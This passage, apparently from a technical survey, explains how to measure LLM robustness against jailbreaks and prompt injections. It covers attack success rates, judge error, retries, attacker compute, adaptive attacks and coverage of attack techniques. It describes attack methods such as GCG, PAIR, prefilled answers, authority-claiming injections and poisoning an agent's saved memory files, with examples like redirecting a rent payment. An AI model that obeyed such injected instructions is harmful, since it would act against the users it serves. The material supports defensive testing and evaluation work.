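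Tool Filter also doesn't help when the attacker wants to misuse a tool that the task requires. An agent that adjusts a rent payment must be able to move money, so an attacker can still try to use an injection to send the money elsewhere. The team would need a narrower rule, such as allowing payments only to accounts the user has paid before, or asking the user to confirm each new account.

CaMeL (2025) controls the agent's steps as well as its tools. It fixes the order of the steps using only the user's request, and software outside the model enforces rules about what each step may do. In the dentist example, the agent could use facts from the reviews in its answer, but text in the reviews could not add a booking to the plan.

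Wang and colleagues consider such designs secure but inflexible. Developers have to build the agent around them, and they suit only tasks where the next step doesn't depend on what the agent reads. An agent with a fixed plan couldn't follow the landlord's notice if it called for a step the user hadn't mentioned. AgentDojo has few tasks that require such steps, so AgentDyn is a better test of how much less useful a fixed plan would make an agent.

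Limits on an agent's actions don't stop injections that need only the tools it is allowed to use. For example, a dentist's review could contain an instruction to describe the dentist as the best in town, and the agent could obey it without taking any forbidden action. Such limits also do little against most jailbreaks, where the harm is in the text of the answer. A chat service without tools therefore has to rely on its prompts and filters, but a team running an agent can often remove the most dangerous actions before adding either.

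## Measuring how hard a model is to break

A team choosing between retraining, a filter and a better prompt will usually compare the attack success rate (ASR) of each. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons often can't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They give the analogy of a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on an old one. If the doctors followed the first group for two years and the second for three, even enrolling more patients wouldn't show which drug is better.

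### What a success rate estimates

An ASR is an estimate of a probability that testers can't observe directly. Chouldechova and colleagues define this probability by a success criterion s, a distribution D of harmful requests, and a set of conditions such as the attacker's access and number of attempts. For a single attempt, it is

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)), P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D,

where P is a request, τ is the attack's change to it and L is the model. Two ASRs are comparable if they estimate probabilities that it makes sense to compare, and if the requests and judge in each test are good substitutes for D and s.

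Many published comparisons fail the first condition. For example, Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG, which optimises a string of tokens to add to the request. The GCG figure came from one answer per request, but for their own attack they sampled 392 and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The gap could therefore come entirely from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings it produces during optimisation.

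The test requests can also be poor substitutes for the harmful requests that matter. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to break the usage rules of large AI companies. Even without any attack, between 31% and 52% of them were scored as successes, depending on the model. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A team can find most of these unsuitable prompts by sending every request to the undefended model in plain words and reading the ones it answers.

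These differences also limit what anyone can conclude from the results in earlier sections. For instance, MixAT's at-least-one ASR of 15% on Zephyr-7B and consistency training's 11% on Gemma 3 27B come from different models, requests, attacks and judges, so they don't show which method is better.

### What 40 requests can show

*MIXAT* tested both CAT and MixAT on the same 40 HarmBench requests. Even a perfect score on so few leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 40 independent tests is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls to 5% when

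p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%.

If a model passes all 40 tests, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 7.2%, so it might still fail one time in 14. The bound is 3.0% with no failures in 100 tests and 1.0% with none in 300.

Small differences between methods are just as uncertain. MixAT failed on six of the 40 requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 29%. DualAT, which trains on paraphrases and continuous attacks separately, failed on nine, for an interval of 12% to 38%. Because both models were tested on the same requests, it is better to compare them on the requests where only one failed. If the methods were equally good, each would be equally likely to fail on any such request. Three such requests would then all favour the same method 25% of the time by chance, and six would do so 3% of the time. A difference of six requests, or 15 points, is therefore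 the smallest that could pass the usual 5% threshold. The gap between MixAT and CAT was 22 requests, which is far too large to be explained by this kind of chance.

These calculations treat the 40 requests as a random sample, although they were the first 40 in the test set that didn't concern copyright. When the MixAT team tested some models on the full set, the differences between models and attacks stayed mostly the same, so 40 requests are enough to separate very different defences. Measuring an ASR of about 15% to within five percentage points either way would take about 200 requests.

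### What repetition does

Few attackers stop after one try. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |

A model with an ASR of 2% in a one-attempt test may therefore fail on most requests when a user keeps trying, but the average doesn't show whether it will. Suppose two out of 100 requests succeed when each is tried once. If every request has a 2% chance per attempt, about 64 will succeed at least once in 50 attempts. If two requests always work and the other 98 never do, the number stays at two. A team has to repeat the attempts to learn which case is closer to the truth.

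Chouldechova and colleagues did this with Llama 2 models and 100 requests, sampling 49 answers to each request at each of 49 settings. Some settings changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The average ASR for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose with temperature. Greater randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce a harmful answer in 49 tries.

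Sampling temperature can affect safety even after adversarial training. *MIXAT* sampled ten answers to each harmful prompt from its adversarially trained Llama-3-8B under GCG attacks. Raising the temperature hardly changed the average attack success rate (ASR), but it made the model more likely to give at least one harmful answer. A team should therefore test at its deployment temperature and sample several answers to each prompt.

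An evaluation should also measure how well plain repetition works. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B with no attack, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge labelled harmful. In Chu and colleagues' own study, the best of 17 attacks reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a defence that stops elaborate attacks may do little against someone who keeps resending the same request. Limiting retries would help, since cutting them from 50 to ten reduces the 64% in the table to 18%, but a determined attacker can open more accounts.

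### How far to trust the judge

A judge model makes two kinds of mistake, and both change the ASR. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that it correctly flags and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured ASR for one attempt is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured ASRs are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones on the first model, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. An overall accuracy figure for a judge therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In one published case, two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they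 rarely made with other models.

If a judge's error rates stay the same before and after training, the measured improvement is too small. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, a true fall in attack success rate from 50% to 20% appears as a fall from 60% to 42%. If training changes the judge's error rates, for example by teaching the model to add a disclaimer to its harmful answers, the measured improvement can be too large.

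Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared Llama-Guard-3-8B, the judge in their Egida experiments, with five human raters, all co-authors. Three raters labelled each of 1,000 responses as safe, unsafe or uncertain. With uncertain labels excluded, the judge agreed with the raters 77.67% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 75.48% of the time. The judge's agreement with individual raters ranged from 74.22% to 81.00%. Agreement between the judge and the raters was high on weapons and cybercrime and lower on fake news.

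The study treats these results as evidence that the judge is reliable, and they do suggest that it disagrees with people about as often as people disagree with each other. They also suggest that people have no shared standard for many of the responses, a problem that a better judge can't fix. A team can reduce this problem by writing down what counts as harmful before testing and by removing requests on which its own staff disagree.

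A judge can also have high agreement and still be useless. If 80% of the responses are safe, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with perfect raters 80% of the time and gives an ASR of zero. Egida carries another risk because Llama Guard 3 both selected the training examples and scored the results. If it consistently mistakes some harmless kind of answer for a harmful one, training will teach the model to avoid that kind of answer, and the ASR will fall without any gain in safety.

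### Auditing a judge by hand

A small team can check its judge in a day or two:

1. Take 50 responses that the judge labelled unsafe and 50 that it labelled safe, chosen at random from each version of the model.
2. Mix them together and hide the judge's verdicts and the version of the model.
3. Have two people label each response against the written definition of harm, with "uncertain" as an option.
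4. Discuss the disagreements, and report how many there were.
5. Correct the ASR separately for each version.

At two minutes per response, labelling two versions takes each person just under seven hours. The correction is

corrected ASR = A · u + (1 − A) · m,

where A is the judge's ASR, u is the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful, and m is the share of unflagged responses that the judge should have flagged.

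In the invented example below, the judge reports that training cut the ASR by 30 points.

| | Judge's ASR | Flagged responses that were harmful | Unflagged responses that were harmful | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 45 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 38.4% |
| After training | 10% | 45 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 23.4% |

The corrected fall is only 15 points, because the judge misses more harmful answers from the trained model. An audit of only the flagged responses would not have found this. The estimate is rough, since eight out of 50 is consistent with a true share of about 8% to 29%. If the team has time to label more responses, it should label unflagged ones from the trained model.

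### Counting the attacker's computation

Two models can both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% within ten attempts even if one fails on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such models by how much computation an attack needs. The idea comes from cryptography, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it.

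For each attempt, they add up the operations used by the target model, the judge and any model that writes the attacks. The attack on each request stops at the first success. Their main measure is the computation needed to reach 50% risk:

C₀.₅ = min over λ of { C̄(λ) : R(λ) ≥ 0.5 }.

Here λ is the number of attempts allowed, R(λ) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ attempts, and C̄(λ) is the average computation used per request.

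The tests used GCG, PAIR (in which another model keeps rewriting the request) and scripted templates tried in random order, each with up to ten attempts. The table gives the results on JailbreakBench for Alibaba's Qwen models, with computation in trillions of operations.

| Model | C₀.₅, GCG | C₀.₅, PAIR | C₀.₅, templates | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | ASR, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 18.2 | 8.5 | 98% | 99% | 100% |
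| Qwen2.5-3B | 196.6 | 36.7 | 14.9 | 79% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 482.0 | 48.3 | 23.2 | 67% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 37.6 | 24.2 | 28% | 96% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 233.3 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 63% | 74% | 84% |

The cost of GCG rose 19.8 times from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, but the cost of templates rose only 2.7 times. A larger model therefore hinders template attacks much less than it hinders GCG.

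Both ratios reflect more than how hard the models are to break. Much of the 19.8-fold increase comes from the computation needed to run a bigger model, rather than from the bigger model resisting more attempts. The largest model has about 14 times as many weights as the smallest, and every GCG step runs the target model more than a hundred times. With templates, the total includes running a judge with eight billion weights. When the target has half a billion, the judge uses most of the computation, so the total overstates what an attacker who reads the answers would need. An attacker may also develop GCG strings on a small model and use them on a larger one. In this study, strings developed on Qwen2.5-0.5B worked against Qwen3-8B on 6% of JailbreakBench requests and 15% of HarmBench requests.

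The attacks take very little computation in absolute terms. An accelerator that sustains 200 trillion operations per second would finish the 482 trillion in the table in less than three seconds. By the earlier estimate, three CAT training steps on one example each would take more computation than that. These measures are more useful for comparing models than for concluding that an attack takes too much computation for anyone to attempt.

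The comparison between the two Qwen3-4B models shows why a team should test more than one kind of attack. SafeRL's additional safety training on prompts in ordinary language reduced PAIR's success rate from 96% to 74% and made both PAIR and templates require more effort, but it raised GCG's success rate from 28% to 63%. "Not reached" in the table means only that GCG's success rate stayed below 50% for ten steps, whereas *MIXAT* ran GCG for 500.

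Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that later training can undo earlier gains. They tested the published stages of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion weights. Templates worked on 50% of HarmBench requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after DPO and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers. A team that fine-tunes a protected model for a new task should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if the new training data is unrelated to safety.

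### Whether more computation favours attack or defence

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared what attackers and defenders gain from more computation. The study mainly tested classifiers with 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights, on tasks such as detecting spam. Attack success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, whether or not the model had undergone adversarial training.

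Adversarial training helped a great deal at first. On the spam task, using 0.001% of the computation that went into training the original model cut the success rate of attacks of one particular strength from 50% to under 10%. After that, the attacker had the advantage, because at any given model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to keep succeeding 2% of the time. For example, if the computation needed for an attack grew with the square root of the computation used for adversarial training, a defender who used four times as much would only double the amount the attacker needed.

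This compares growth rates, and it doesn't mean that attacks take more compute in total. The defender trains the model once, whereas the attackers in this study had to optimise each input separately. Howe and colleagues also trained against GCG, and note that methods that use less compute, such as continuous attacks, might shift the balance towards the defender.

Size alone didn't reliably protect a model. On the spam task, attacks worked more often on a model with 6.7 billion weights than on one with 124 million. But adversarial training became more effective as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continued. That prediction extrapolates from classifiers, and it offers little to a small team that can't train a much larger model. Such a team would probably gain far more from its first modest round of adversarial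 training than from its fifth.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Developers usually adjust a defence until it handles the attacks they have, so the weaknesses that remain are mostly ones that a static test misses and an adaptive attacker looks for. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences whose originally reported attack success rates were near zero. The learned attacker likewise defeated Meta-SecAlign, even though attacks on that model had a low success rate on AgentDojo.

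A small team can run a modest adaptive test. One PAIR run in *Risk Under Pressure*, with 200 requests and up to ten attempts on each, took between half an hour and an hour on a single L40S, a mid-range accelerator. PAIR revises its prompts based on the model's answers but has no information about the defence, so a stricter test would also give the attacker model a description of it.

The result means little unless the team reports three details with it:

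- **Budget:** the number of requests, the attempts allowed on each, and the computation and staff time used. It helps to give the ASR after one, five, ten and twenty attempts. If it is still rising at the end, the attacker ran out of budget before the model's weaknesses ran out.
- **Access:** whether the attacker could see the weights, the full answers, a filter's scores or a description of the defence.
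- **Stopping rule:** what ended the attack on each request, who or what decided that it had succeeded, and when the team stopped improving the attack.

The stopping rule matters because an attack that continues until the judge flags an answer as harmful gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, independently each time, then an attack allowed up to 50 attempts per request will be recorded as succeeding on 64% of requests, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

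One of Ehghaghi and colleagues' examples seems to contain such a mistake. The original request was for help downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth attempt, the attacker model had turned it into a question about downloading open-source software, and the target gave a harmless answer. The judge, which had received the rewritten prompt instead of the original goal, labelled the answer unsafe, and the test recorded a success. A team should give the judge the original goal as well, and check by hand every success it plans to report.

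If an attack never succeeds against the defended model, the team should also run it on the undefended model. If it fails there too, the first result is no evidence of safety.

### Cheap substitutes for a full attack suite

A team may have enough compute to run one thorough test but not to repeat it for every setting it tries. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, looked for quick tests that predict the result of a thorough one. Their thorough test combined six attacks, which together produced 727 candidate prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, or about 7.2 million attempts across 33 small open models. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of its 727 candidates drew an answer that two judge models both labelled harmful.

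Researchers compared the full set of attacks with three substitutes. Direct prompting sends the request unchanged and takes one answer. Prefilling does the same but supplies an agreeable opening for the answer. The third is a continuous attack on the embeddings. On an H100, the full set took an average of 1,731 seconds per request, the embedding attack about five, and the other two about one each. At $2 an hour, testing one model on all 300 requests would cost about $290 with the full set and 17 cents with direct prompting.

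Direct prompting ranked models surprisingly well. Across model families, its rank correlation with the full test was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two methods. Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.83, so the two tests ordered about 92% of model pairs the same way, ignoring ties. Direct prompting also ranked versions of Llama-3-8B saved at different points during safety training well, so a team could use it to decide which versions to test fully.

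Direct prompting was much worse at predicting the actual ASR. It usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the full test broke almost every time. Across versions of Llama 3 8B, its linear correlation with the full test was only 0.62, and several versions had direct success rates near zero. A low score on direct prompting therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe. Embedding attacks gave a better linear fit, so a team with access to the weights could use these attacks to roughly estimate the ASR.

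Direct prompting also needs a fairly large set of requests. With fewer than 50, embedding attacks ranked the models better. If plain requests succeed 2% of the time, a test with 50 of them will have no successes 36% of the time, and the model will look the same as one on which they never succeed. With 300 requests, this happens about 0.2% of the time. Beyer and colleagues expect that more robust models will require even more.

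*MIXAT* shows that a small direct test can mislead after adversarial training. On Llama-3-8B, plain requests never succeeded against either CAT or MixAT, but at-least-one ASR was 82.5% for CAT and 25% for MixAT. On Qwen2.5-32B, both direct scores were again zero, and the gap in at-least-one ASR was even wider. One reason is that forty requests are too few for direct prompting to work well as a test. Another is probably that both methods train the model to refuse plain harmful requests, so its score on those requests improves even if it remains weak against disguised ones. Tests with embedding attacks may have the same problem, because both methods train against them too.

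A team that has trained on something close to the quick test should therefore run at least one rewording attack before discarding any version of its model. Beyer and colleagues tested only models, mostly with fewer than ten billion weights, and only on jailbreaks, so their results are not evidence that a quick test can predict how well a filter works or how an agent will handle prompt injections.

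## Measuring how much of the attack space has been tested

An attack success rate (ASR) measures only the attacks included in a test, so a team also needs to measure coverage, which is how much of a defined set of attacks or risks the test includes.

### Risks, techniques and parts of the system

Researchers use "coverage" to mean three different things. It can refer to the harmful outcomes a test looked for, such as a wrong payment or a leaked password, or to the techniques the attacks used. It can also refer to the parts of the system the attacks came through, such as an email, a web page or a file that the agent keeps between sessions. A test can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in the others.

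Suppose a team tests a banking agent for three risks, using four techniques. Each cell in this invented grid gives the number of successful attacks and the number of attempts.

| | Claimed authority | Fake system message | Another language | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | 72 of 90 | – | – | – |
| Leaked account data | 3 of 10 | – | – | – |
| Deleted records | – | – | – | – |

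The ASR is 75%, but the test covers only two of the 12 cells (17%). A team that made eight attempts in every cell and succeeded 24 times would have an ASR of 25% and full coverage. If the first team trains the agent on its 75 successful attacks, the agent will mostly learn to distrust claims of authority. A grid that also separated emails, web pages and saved files would have 36 cells. If all the first team's attacks arrived by email, its test would cover only two of those cells (6%).

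Coverage also depends on how finely the grid divides the attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories an attack tool activates, so six successful attacks could give full coverage. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, measured one automated search at three levels of detail. The search found working prompt injections for all six classes in their taxonomy (100%), 31 of the 34 techniques (91%) and 78 of the 132 sub-techniques (59%).

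These figures count a technique only if an attack using it succeeded, which is different from counting the techniques a team has tried:

tested coverage = cells with at least one attempt / all cells

successful coverage = cells with at least one success / all cells.

A team collecting training data wants high successful coverage, while a team checking a finished model wants high tested coverage and low successful coverage. For example, the same search found working attacks for 31 techniques on Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B, but for only nine on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku's count was lower because it resisted most of the attacks tried, although its test was also smaller and used a stricter rule for counting a technique.

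### What the public benchmarks leave out

The audit by Iyer and colleagues applies this kind of grid to public benchmarks. The grid's four rows are the attacker's targets, which come from STRIDE, a long-established scheme for listing threats to software. Its six columns are techniques, each defined by the layer of defence it gets past. For instance, persuasion gets past a model's safety training, and obfuscation gets past filters that inspect the input. In the table below, H stands for HarmBench, I for InjecAgent and A for AgentDojo.

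| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images and audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | H (partial) | H | H | H (partial) | – | – |
| Hijacked actions | – | – | – | – | I, A | – |
| Leaked information | – | – | – | – | I, A | – |
| Disrupted service | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Together the benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells. Iyer and colleagues' table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, although they write that the three benchmarks have no cells in common. Only HarmBench shares no cells with the others. A team that runs both agent benchmarks tests the same two cells twice, which is useful but doesn't widen its coverage.

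Iyer and colleagues checked how much the result depends on their choices. Adding three more benchmarks, including JailbreakBench, covered no new cells. Excluding the two cells that HarmBench only partially covers reduced the number of covered cells to four (17%). Counting attack types instead of cells changed the result most. About 80% of the 507 types in their taxonomy fall into covered cells, because researchers have studied those cells most. They prefer to count by cell, since a cell with few known attack types may be neglected rather than safe. Neither figure measures the risk to a particular service.

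Classifying attacks is also partly a matter of judgement. Two specialists independently sorted 115 attacks and chose the same cell 86% of the time. The taxonomy lists no attack types for leaking information through indirect injection, even though 544 of InjecAgent's test cases belong there. An empty cell in a taxonomy is therefore weak evidence that no such attack exists.

The audit covers only six public benchmarks, and Iyer and colleagues warn that private test suites may fill more cells. But a small team that relies on public benchmarks doesn't benefit from those suites.

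A team also doesn't need to fill all 24 cells. A chat service without tools can drop the row for hijacked actions, and a team that rents its model can drop attacks that require access to the weights. But the empty row for disrupted service matters to anyone who pays by the token. Iyer and colleagues cite attacks that made reasoning models write up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A judge that scores only the answer would miss such an attack. To detect it, a team has to record the tokens, time and cost of each response, which none of the six benchmarks does.

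### Counting the techniques that work

AutoPI is a red-teaming program for indirect prompt injection. It uses PIATLAS, a taxonomy that sorts injections by how the text is built, with classes such as obfuscation and social engineering. For each test scenario, a language model writes one injection for every sub-technique, and the program then reworks the ones that fail. It needs no training and no access to the target's weights.

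Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with other attackers on AgentDojo, using Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack, and Climbing the Hill (CtH) trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The ASRs below are from runs in which every attacker had the same amount of computation. The coverage figures come from longer runs of PIMiner and CtH.

| Attacker | ASR | Techniques with a success | Techniques among 98 successes | Jaccard distance |
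|---|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 16.5 | 0.33 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 20.4 | 0.60 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 22.9 | 0.75 |

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI but used far fewer techniques, and more than 99% of its successful injections claimed some kind of authority. A team that trained only on CtH's successes would have a large but repetitive dataset.

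The column for 98 successes adjusts for sample size, because an attacker with 800 successes has more chances to show a rare technique than one with 100. Damianakis and Psounis drew many samples of 98 successes from each attacker and averaged the number of techniques per sample. AutoPI still led, but its advantage over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5. Nearly all of PIMiner's techniques appear in a typical sample of 98, but about eight of AutoPI's are too rare to show up.

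Jaccard distance measures how much two injections differ. If A and B are the sets of techniques in each, it is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose one injection claims authority and urgency, while another claims authority and imitates a system message. Together they use three techniques and share one, so the distance between them is 0.67. The table gives the average distance over pairs of successful injections. This measure favours AutoPI somewhat, because its injections tend to combine fewer techniques, and shorter lists of techniques overlap less often.

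Small samples favour attackers that combine many techniques in each injection. On another benchmark, IPI Arena, no attacker had more than 13 successes. Samples of eight successes contained 16.9 techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for AutoPI. PIMiner's injections carried an average of 5.2 technique labels, compared with 1.6 for AutoPI's. PIMiner also led on AgentDojo when Damianakis and Psounis cut those samples to eight, and AutoPI overtook it only at about 60 successes. A small team with a dozen working attacks therefore can't conclude much about which search tool covers more techniques.

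### When one taxonomy writes and marks the test

A weakness of AutoPI's coverage score is that it counts PIATLAS techniques, which the program also uses to write its attacks. An attacker that works through a list will naturally score well against that list, even if many of the items differ only in name. Damianakis and Psounis also created PIATLAS, so the list isn't independent of them either.

They tried to limit the problem in two ways. First, they credit each successful injection with the techniques found in its text, rather than the one it was supposed to use. In three separate calls, Claude Opus 5.5 reads only that text and lists the techniques it finds, and a technique normally counts if it appears in at least two of the three lists. This mattered because only 73% of the successes from AutoPI's sweep contained the sub-technique that the program had specified.

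Labelling the text keeps AutoPI from being credited with techniques it didn't use, but the labels still come from the PIATLAS taxonomy, so the other check doesn't use a taxonomy. It hides the attacker's goal in each injection, converts the remaining text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distances between these lists. It also computes a Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different injections in a sample. The score is 1 if all the injections are identical and equals the sample size if they have nothing in common.

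This check only partly supports AutoPI. In samples of 98 successes, AutoPI and PIMiner both had a Vendi score of 9.7. When a different model did the conversion, PIMiner scored 13.9 and AutoPI scored between 10.6 and 11.8. But AutoPI led with both models on the harder scenarios, where AgentDojo's standard injection had failed. Some of its advantage in the technique count may therefore come from sharing a taxonomy with the scoring, but probably not all of it.

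A team that writes its tests from a list can have someone label the attacks without seeing which item each one came from. It can also sort a sample of the attacks using an unrelated taxonomy. If coverage is high on one and low on the other, the attacks are probably less varied than they look.

### Reading a coverage curve

A coverage curve shows how many cells a search has filled as it goes on. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AutoRedClaw* for agents such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions, memories and skills in files between sessions. Their grid crosses nine risks with 12 attack strategies, giving 108 pairs. They test each pair at two stages. The inject stage tests whether outside content can get a malicious instruction into one of the agent's files, and the trigger stage tests whether the agent acts on an instruction that is already there.

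The first 500 successful attacks covered more than 95 pairs at the trigger stage (88%) and more than 65 at the inject stage (60%), and both counts were still rising. Each successful attack cost less than $0.10 to generate, so a small team could afford a search of this size.

It isn't clear whether the 500 attacks are for each stage or for both together. This affects the comparison because 46.1% of trigger attacks worked, compared with 20.1% of inject attacks. If the 500 attacks cover both stages, the inject curve is based on many fewer successes and would be lower for that reason alone.

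A simple calculation helps to judge such a curve. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the number of types one would expect to see after n random draws from K equally likely types:

K · [1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ].

For 108 pairs, this gives about 97 after 250 draws and 107 after 500. If every pair were equally easy to attack, reaching 95 pairs within 500 successes would therefore be no better than choosing pairs evenly at random. In practice some pairs are much harder, and Li and colleagues say an unguided generator keeps returning to a few familiar ones. To counter this, they track how many samples they have collected for each pair and tell the generator to favour those with the fewest.

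The same formula shows why a curve can look flat too early. The first 50 draws find about 40 of the 108 types, while the 50 draws after the 200th find only about six. After all 250 draws, ten or eleven types are still missing.

A curve can also flatten because the search is too narrow. Damianakis and Psounis ran a second version of AutoPI that only rewrote AgentDojo's standard injection. With 529 attempts per scenario, it broke 67.0% of the scenarios, far more than the full sweep. But it found all 20 of its techniques by attempt 100, while the full sweep, against the same model, had found 24 by attempt 100 and 31 by attempt 529. Someone who saw only the narrower search's curve might have concluded that the model had just 20 weaknesses.

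Once coverage flattens, continuing the same search is unlikely to fill many new cells soon. That is a good reason to start from different attacks or target the empty cells directly.

The choice of grid also affects the curve. Li and colleagues also distinguish five kinds of file, so the full grid has 108 × 2 × 5 = 1,080 cells. They used their results to build a benchmark of 330 cases, which covers 100 of the 108 pairs of risk and strategy (93%). But only 300 of these cases involve the agent's saved files, so they can fill at most 28% of the full grid.

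The grid should include saved files because older tests don't cover them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ASRs of at most 1% on AgentDojo, whose injections arrive in tool results, but 64.7% and 62.0% on the inject cases in the new benchmark. Part of that gap comes from selection, since the new benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on an agent running another model. Even so, a team whose agent keeps such files can't rely on its AgentDojo score.

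### Leaving out one family at a time

Gaps in a training set's coverage matter only if they leave the model vulnerable. Leave-one-family-out testing measures this directly. A team sorts its attacks into families, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the family left out, and repeats the process until each family has been left out once. Egida also tests on held-out attack styles, but uses a single fixed split between training and testing.

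It helps to compare three ASRs for each family f: U_f for the undefended model, L_f for a model trained without the family, and I_f for a model trained with it. The share of the possible gain that the other families provide is

(U_f − L_f) / (U_f − I_f).

In the invented example below, training on the other families provides most of the protection against role-play and code formatting, but little against translation.

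| Family left out | Undefended | Trained without it | Trained with it | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60% | 15% | 5% | 82% |
| Translation | 40% | 30% | 4% | 28% |
| Code formatting | 50% | 12% | 6% | 86% |

The average ASR on left-out families is 19%, which hides the problem with translation. A team should therefore report each family separately and keep in mind the family the defense handles worst when considering attacks that haven't been invented yet.

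*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applied the procedure to a detector for attempts to extract a model's system prompt. There were four attack families, and each round used about 8,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, half of them harmless. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks from the family it hadn't seen, with no false alarms. The detection rate may be this high partly because the four families resemble one another. They all aim to make a model reveal the same thing, whereas jailbreaks can ask for almost anything.

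The method's weak point is how it defines a family. If a team counts "rewrite in the past tense" and "rewrite as a report" as separate families, leaving one out tests very little because the two are so similar. Protection may not carry over to a different kind of attack. In *MIXAT*, for example, training on paraphrases was much less effective against strings optimised token by token.

Training on a narrow set of attacks can even make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a prompt injection experiment in which researchers added training attacks that clustered around two templates. The attack success rate on an unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite work on jailbreaks in which more varied training data improved resistance to unseen attacks, with the amount of data held constant. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no significant benefit from variety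 in Egida, but all their attacks were fixed rewordings. The benefit probably depends on adding techniques that really differ. AutoPI's successful attacks would be useful for testing this, but Damianakis and Psounis haven't yet trained a model on them.

With five families, the procedure takes five training runs plus one for the final model. The six runs cost $18 at $3 each for scripted attacks on a small model, or $66 at MixAT's $11 each, not counting the tests. The results apply to the training method rather than the final model, which has trained on every family. To test the final model on an unseen family, a team has to keep one more family out of all the runs. If the team changes the training in response to that family's results, the family no longer counts as unseen.

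### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Leave-one-family-out testing uses known attacks to stand in for unknown ones. Another statistical approach, Good-Turing estimation, uses the number of kinds seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts, and ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species they have missed.

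Suppose a team has collected 60 successful attacks and labelled each with its main technique. It finds 16 techniques. Three are common and account for 43 of the attacks, four appear twice each, and nine appear once each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success uses a new technique is

f₁ / n = 9 / 60 = 15%,

where f₁ is the number of techniques seen exactly once and n is the number of successes. To see why, imagine removing each of the 60 attacks in turn and asking whether its technique still appears among the other 59. For nine of them it doesn't, so each of those would have counted as new if it had come last.

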